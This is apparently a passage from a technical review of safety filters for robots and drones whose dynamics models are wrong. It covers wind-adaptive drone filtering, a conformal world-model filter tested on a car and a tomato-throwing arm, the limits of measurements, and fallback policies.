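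These tests relied on good information about the change. The team simulated the sensors and worked out the wind bounds for different fan speeds in advance, so the drone had to detect the wind but not learn how strong it could be. The method also needs an accurate model of the drone, and the team has run it online with at most four state variables.

When there are too many state variables, the safety value can't be computed on a grid, and a neural network that represents it takes too long to retrain in flight. In *From Space to Time*, Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) therefore train the network beforehand for many possible changes. Their method, SPACE2TIME, treats wind that varies from place to place as wind that varies over time, because a moving drone experiences it that way. The designer has to supply the maximum wind, a limit on how quickly the wind changes with position, and a refuge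 where the drone is safe even in the strongest wind.

During flight, the drone measures the wind and how fast it is rising, and calculates

time to return = (maximum wind − current wind) / rate of increase

If the maximum wind speed is 10 meters per second and the current wind is 4 and rising by 2 every second, the wind will reach the maximum in three seconds. The filter then uses the safety value for a drone that must be able to reach its refuge within those three seconds while the wind keeps rising at the same rate.

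The simulated drone had to visit ten goals between tall buildings, where the wind grew stronger toward the ground. Each controller flew 50 runs with different winds. The table compares SPACE2TIME with a controller that assumes the strongest wind everywhere and with one that assumes the current wind will not change. "Grid" and "network" are methods of computing the safety values.

| Assumption about the wind | Runs with a violation | Average closest distance to a goal |
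|---|---|---|
| Strongest wind everywhere, grid | 0% | 1.95 |
| Current wind lasts, grid | 96% | 1.09 |
| Current wind lasts, network | 90% | 1.19 |
| SPACE2TIME, grid | 2% | 0.78 |
| SPACE2TIME, network | 34% | 1.02 |

The first controller used a bound that was too high for most of the city, and in many runs it never left its refuge. The controllers that assumed the current wind would last used a bound that became too low as soon as they descended. SPACE2TIME did much better with the grid, but the grid is impractical for larger systems. The network version still violated the constraints in a third of the runs, largely because of errors in the learned safety values. Many of those violations occurred outside the windy areas, so a correction for wind could not have prevented them.

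On a real drone, the network version was safe in all five trials, while the version that assumed constant wind crashed in four of five. In place of real wind, the team added artificial disturbances to the position data that the controller received.

### Correcting a faulty world model

A robot that acts on camera images may use a learned world model instead of written equations. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), warns that an optimizer can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The robot may therefore encounter the model's errors more often than it would by chance.

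*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses a safety filter that corrects for such errors. At each step, the filter measures the distance between the internal representation that the world model predicted and the one the model infers from the new camera image. From recent distances, it uses adaptive conformal inference to set a radius around the next prediction, then finds the lowest safety value within that radius. If this value is too low, a safe policy takes over. The radius starts at its maximum because the filter has no recent errors to use yet.

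In one test, a simulated car learned its world model on normal ground and then drove through a slippery area, where it moved 1.5 times as fast. The new filter's prediction error rose immediately, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle. A competing filter measured uncertainty by how much several networks disagreed, but their disagreement stayed low until the crash because they all made the same error. Another filter compared its safety value with a target computed from the same world model, and it also failed to detect the change at first.

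The neural-network versions of SOOPER and of Vignola and colleagues' algorithm can miss an error that all their networks share.

Cao and Bansal also ran 480 hardware tests, in which a robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. The arm replayed recorded movements, half of which had originally failed, and each filter could intervene. In one set of tests, the world model received images ten steps old, a delay of two thirds of a second, and the best competing filter prevented half as many failures as Cao and Bansal's. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the filter based on disagreement also prevented many failures, while the other two competitors prevented few.

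In a simulated task with delayed images or the wrong time step, the disagreement filter had the fewest failures, but the robot often stalled. With the new filter, the robot failed somewhat more often but also completed the task more often.

The theorem behind the new filter gives a weak guarantee. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but not how often the robot fails. With the hardware settings, the error in a run of T steps can exceed the radius in up to a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of them, which is 62 steps in a run of 100. This limit holds with a probability of only 75%. The theorem also assumes that the run resembles the calibration data, which may not be true once the filter starts to intervene. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method is reactive and offers no formal safety guarantee, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the experiments.

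### What measurements cannot settle

All these corrections depend on measurements, which can refute an assumption but cannot confirm it for states the plant has never visited. For the pendulum with the wrong length, gravity changes the 0.8-meter rod's speed by less than the designer's bound of 0.735 whenever the rod is within 53 degrees of hanging straight down. The bound fails only at higher angles, so an agent that swings the rod gently could collect a million perfect measurements without contradicting it.

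Knowing the equations helps here because the agent can estimate the length from small swings and use it to predict the effect of gravity at horizontal. But the prediction fails if the equations have the wrong structure, as with the motor whose braking weakens at high speed.

Evidence that contradicts the prior knowledge may also come too late. Suppose the agent measures the effect of gravity as the rod falls through horizontal, and retreats if the average measurement exceeds 0.735 by three standard deviations, a threshold chosen to avoid false alarms. With a normally distributed push and no torque noise, one measurement reveals the mistake only about 12% of the time, but the average of ten reveals it more than 99% of the time. An agent that passes horizontal slowly at first can therefore discover the error safely. But if the rod first passes horizontal with a predicted speed of 5.0 and the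 permitted noise, taking the first measurement carries a 28% risk of a violation.

The methods for updating safety values have the same weakness. Each HJ-Patch update brings its safe set closer to the true one, but a sudden change may leave the drone in a state it can't escape from. Tonkens and colleagues state that their filter does not guarantee safety in that situation. SPACE2TIME's simulated drone measured the wind four times per second but made 40 control decisions per second, so its only protection between measurements was its assumption about how fast the wind could rise.

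### A fallback policy built on the same mistake

Once the agent detects a problem, a fallback policy that comes from the wrong model may not keep it safe. At a speed of 6 radians per second, for example, the pendulum's stay torque is 40 newton-meters, which would stop a 1-meter rod in one step. On a 0.8-meter rod, the torque overshoots and leaves the rod turning backward at about 2.9 radians per second before accounting for gravity, which is still safe. On a 0.7-meter rod, the backward speed is about 5.7, and gravity can raise it to 6.8, so the torque can cause the kind of violation it was supposed to prevent.

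A gentler action would tolerate a larger error. Half the torque would leave the speed at about 3.5 on the 1-meter rod and 0.4 on the 0.7-meter rod, both within the limit even with the worst effect of gravity. Both torques are safe according to the model, but the safety of the smaller one depends less on the rod's exact length. In other situations, a stronger action is better. Fisac and colleagues apply the action that raises the predicted safety value most, rather than the smallest sufficient correction, because the extra distance from danger protects the drone if the model is wrong.

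The rule that decides when to switch to the fallback policy can have the same error as the policy itself. If SOOPER's models are all wrong in the same way, the agent may switch too late, and a fallback policy trained in the same simulator may then fail too. According to Wang and colleagues, a policy that learned from simulated experience can retain the simulator's biases even if it no longer uses the simulator. A cautious policy may still have enough margin to cope, as SOOPER's fallback policies did when Wendl and colleagues added noise that was absent from training.

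A fallback policy is most useful when it relies on different knowledge than the main controller does. An engineer could test it separately on the real plant, starting from the states in which the agent would call it, or build it from simpler hardware. For example, a friction brake on the pendulum works without an estimate of the motor's effect. It cannot overshoot, and it slows a shorter rod of the same mass even faster. The engineer still has to choose the speed at which the brake engages, which requires knowing some limit on how much the speed can rise in a single step.
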